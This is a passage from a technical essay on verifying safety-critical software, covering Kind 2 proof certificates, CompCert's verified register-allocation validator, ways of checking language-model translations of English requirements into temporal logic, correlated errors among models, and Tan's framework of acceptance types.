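3. The statement implies the property that the engineer wanted. In this example they are the same.

Harder properties need a stronger statement, or a second step that covers several previous cycles. Finding a stronger statement can take a lot of searching, which the checker does not have to repeat.

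The team avoided having to trust the solver by using CVC4, which outputs a detailed proof of its reasoning. A much smaller program then checks every step, using 5,300 lines of code and 444 lines of proof rules.

The certificate would not apply to the original program if Kind 2 had translated it incorrectly. Engineers write their models in Lustre, a programming language for control systems, and Kind 2 translates them into its own internal logic. The team checked this translation with the redundancy method. A second model checker, JKind, also translates Lustre, but a different team wrote it in a different programming language. Kind 2 combines both translations into one system, feeds them the same inputs and tries to prove that they always agree on whether the property holds. Mebsout and Tinelli acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct translation. Users still have to trust, among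 other things, that Kind 2 and JKind do not have identical defects.

The team tested the method on problems that Kind 2 could solve within five minutes. It produced and checked a proof of the property for about 80% of them, and a complete proof, including the translation, for 60%. Most failures came from gaps in CVC4's ability to write proofs. Some proofs could also contain a placeholder rule that allows any conclusion, which CVC4's developers planned to phase out. The whole process took less than about ten times as long as proving the property alone. A project using that version would have had to reject any proof that used the placeholder and find another way to verify results that lacked a complete proof.

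### CompCert's register allocator

The verified C compiler CompCert uses a register allocator that has not been proved correct. A processor can compute only with values in its few registers, and a program may have hundreds of variables, so the allocator decides which variable goes in which register and when to move one out to memory. A second program, the validator, checks the allocator's output every time. The validator has been proved correct, so for this step at least, CompCert does not have to assume that the two tools have different defects.

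In this example, the variables a and b start in registers r1 and r2, and the rest of the program reads c from r1.

| Step | Source program | Allocator's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d := 5 | r2 := 5 |
| 2 | c := a + b | r1 := r1 + r2 |

The validator works backwards from the end. For r1 to contain c after step 2, r1 must contain a and r2 must contain b just before step 2. But step 1 overwrites r2 with 5, so the validator rejects the allocation. If the allocator had put d in r3, the validator would have reached the start of the program with the requirement that r1 contain a and r2 contain b. Both are there at the start, so it would have accepted the allocation.

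Rideau and Leroy (2010), in *Validating register allocation and spilling*, describe this method and a computer-checked proof that it is sound. A page from Inria, the French research institute, points out that developers can therefore try different allocation algorithms without any new proofs. The November 2026 paper *CompCert4Lean* (2026) shows this in practice. Its team used AI coding agents to port CompCert to Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The port has a new, unverified allocator, whose output must pass the verified validator, as in version 3.17 of CompCert itself. (CompCert calls the language of the allocated program LTL, but it has nothing to do with linear temporal logic.)

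The allocator could even be a language model. The validator would reject its bad allocations, so they would waste time but not reach the compiled program. Tan notes that if a checker is proved sound, there is no need to show that it is independent of the tool it checks.

### A sentence has nothing exact to compare

Both checks rely on exact definitions of the languages they compare, and English has no exact definition. If one translator writes U for the relief valve and another writes W, somebody has to ask the author which is right.

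The same problem appears when writing the checker's requirements in Pothon's form: "The checker shall report an error if the formula for this sentence is not equivalent to ...". To complete that requirement for every future sentence, the developers would need the translation rules that nobody has. A second language model could compare each formula with its sentence, but its user would have to show that it reliably reports formulas that do not match the author's meaning, which is as hard as showing that the translator writes correct formulas.

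Some partial checks are still useful.

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: a program compares the formulas from two translators | At least one is wrong, or the sentence has two readings | An error that both translators make |
| Back-translation: a program turns the formula back into English | How the formula differs from the original sentence, if the new sentence is precise | A difference that the English wording hides |
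| Consistency: a program looks for contradictions among all the formulas | Some formulas are too strong, or the requirements themselves conflict | Formulas that are too weak |

When two formulas are not equivalent, the program can also produce a run on which they differ, and an engineer can ask the author about that run.

Back-translation is the feedback method applied to prose. If a language model turns G(high implies X(open U normal)) back into English, it may well write that the valve stays open until pressure is normal, and it could easily write the same for the weak version. That sentence matches the original, so the check would pass whichever version the author wanted. Fixed rules can produce more precise English, such as "stays open until pressure is normal, which must happen eventually", but a person still has to notice that the original did not include the last part.

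Consistency checks are better at finding formulas that are too strong than formulas that are too weak. Suppose another requirement keeps the valve shut during maintenance. If pressure can be high during maintenance, the two formulas conflict, and engineers will discover that one of the requirements needs an exception. But weakening a formula cannot create a contradiction. If a translator leaves out half of a requirement, the set of formulas may look more consistent than it would with a complete translation.

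### When both translators are wrong

Comparing two translators helps most if they make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 50 out of 1,000 sentences wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only two or three sentences, and the comparison will still catch those where their wrong formulas differ. But if they make the same 30 mistakes, they will agree on 960 sentences and 30 of those formulas will be wrong, so the comparison will have reduced the error rate only from 5% to about 3%.

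The best-known evidence against assuming independence is an experiment in ordinary programming that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities, without working together, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same requirements, and the researchers ran every version on a million random tests. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as expected if the failures had been independent. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

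Language models have a similar problem. Tan cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 models. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Tan also cites a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, who found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. These results make it hard to argue that two models are dissimilar just because different companies built them. Neither result is about temporal logic, however, so a project would have to measure how often its own translators make the same mistake.

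The results also weaken the case for using two translators at TQL-5 in place of one at TQL-4. FAQ D.7's suggestions work for ordinary tools because separate teams write separate rules. Two AI companies may have separate teams but still train their models on much of the same text, in which people often use "until" without thinking about whether the second event must ever happen. Evidence that the companies shared no staff or code would therefore not establish that their models would translate a requirement differently.

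A specialist could instead write a formula for each requirement without seeing the translator's, and a program could check whether the two are equivalent. Tan lists this kind of independent re-derivation among the evidence that can support fidelity. The translator's formula cannot influence the specialist, although the specialist and the translator may still miss the same ambiguity. However, the specialist has to formalise every requirement, so the translator saves no specialist time. The method might still be worthwhile for the few requirements on which safety most depends.

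### Restricted English

Another option is to have the language model only rewrite each requirement in restricted English, a limited set of sentence forms with exact definitions. A person compares the result with the original and approves it, and an ordinary program then turns the approved sentence into logic by fixed rules. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) could do the last step. It translates structured English into temporal logic, and its sentences have set places for elements such as the condition, component, timing and required response.

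Each sentence form has a written translation rule, so a project could qualify the last step much as Ansys qualified the code generator KCG. The tool would behave the same way if the project switched language models.

The step from ordinary prose to restricted English would remain unqualified, so a human reviewer would have to catch any changes in meaning. Ma and colleagues' aerospace system also used fixed rules for the last step, and it still produced some wrong formulas.

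Restricted English makes the review easier because the reviewer does not have to read LTL, but it introduces a new risk because its words have narrower meanings than they do in ordinary English. Suppose the restricted language defines "until" as W (weak until), which does not require the awaited condition ever to occur. A reviewer who wants pressure to return to normal eventually may approve "the valve shall stay open until pressure is normal", because in ordinary English the sentence seems to include that requirement. The tool would then correctly produce a formula that the reviewer did not want.

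A better-designed language would not have the word "until" on its own. Authors would have to choose between two phrases, for example:

- "until pressure is normal, which must happen"
- "until pressure is normal, if that ever happens"

The language model could suggest an option, but the reviewer would at least see that there was a choice. A project could apply the same approach to conditions by requiring authors to specify whether the valve may open when pressure is not high.

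The project could go further and make the restricted sentence the official requirement, with the original prose as only a draft. Tan observes that if the authoritative requirement is already formal, the gap between requirement and formula can disappear, or a proof can cover it. A translation error in the sense used so far is then impossible, because there is no separate English requirement to depart from. The official requirement can still be wrong for the aircraft or the car, and the engineers who validate requirements would have to find that out, but they would at least be examining the same statement that the model checker uses.

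### What each kind of acceptance guarantees

Tan's framework, published in October 2026, helps track which steps depend on a proof and which depend on a person. It divides an engineering project into small units of work and assigns each unit one of five types, according to how its result is accepted.

| Type | How the project gets or accepts the result | What this guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A | A deterministic program checks each AI output against an approved formal statement | Every accepted output meets the formal statement, if the program is sound |
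| B | A statistical test, set up on a trusted sample, decides which AI outputs to accept | With a stated confidence, the error rate among accepted outputs is below a limit, and the test accepts at least a minimum share |
| C | An authorised person accepts an AI draft, or does the work with AI advice | The person made the decision, and the record shows what the AI contributed |
| D | An established tool does the work, because AI would add nothing of value | No AI output replaces the tool's result |
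| E | The work is done without AI, usually by people | No AI output contributes to the result |

The types are not grades on one scale, since a type A check of a trivial property may be worth less than a careful type C review. The type C guarantee covers only the procedure and does not make a correct result more likely. Tan separately records whether a unit is ready, meaning the project has the evidence its type requires. If nobody in an organisation has the authority to approve formulas, for instance, AI is not yet allowed to take part in that unit.

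Writing a formula from prose is a separate unit in this framework, and Tan puts the final acceptance of an AI-drafted formula under type C. Programs can do parts of the work, such as checking that the formula is well formed, that its units are consistent, or that a pressure limit matches the table it came from. If the project later changes the formula, it has to repeat every check that relied on the old version.

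Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written program for the part's geometry passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt, but an engineer still had to judge whether the geometry was adequate in ways the checks did not cover. Later, some calculated stresses looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was accurate enough, so those results also went to an engineer. The trial covers a single case, and Tan ran it, so it shows how the method works but not how many errors it prevents.

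The framework also includes a formula for comparing an AI-assisted process with the one it replaces. Suppose an AI writes controllers, a sound model checker accepts those that satisfy their formulas, and engineers write the rest as they did before. If the engineers do as well on the rejected cases as they would have without the AI, then

change in the share of correct controllers = P × (q − γ)

P is the share of AI-written controllers that the model checker accepts. For those cases, q is the share that the engineers would have got wrong, and γ is the share of accepted controllers that satisfy the formula but not the requirement. With invented figures of P = 90%, q = 5% and γ = 2%, the share of correct controllers rises by 2.7 percentage points. If the translator's formulas are worse and γ is 8%, the share falls by 2.7 points, even though every proof is correct.

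γ depends on how faithful the formulas are and how often a controller exploits a gap in them, not on whether the model checker is sound. Tan warns that γ may be difficult or impossible to estimate exactly.
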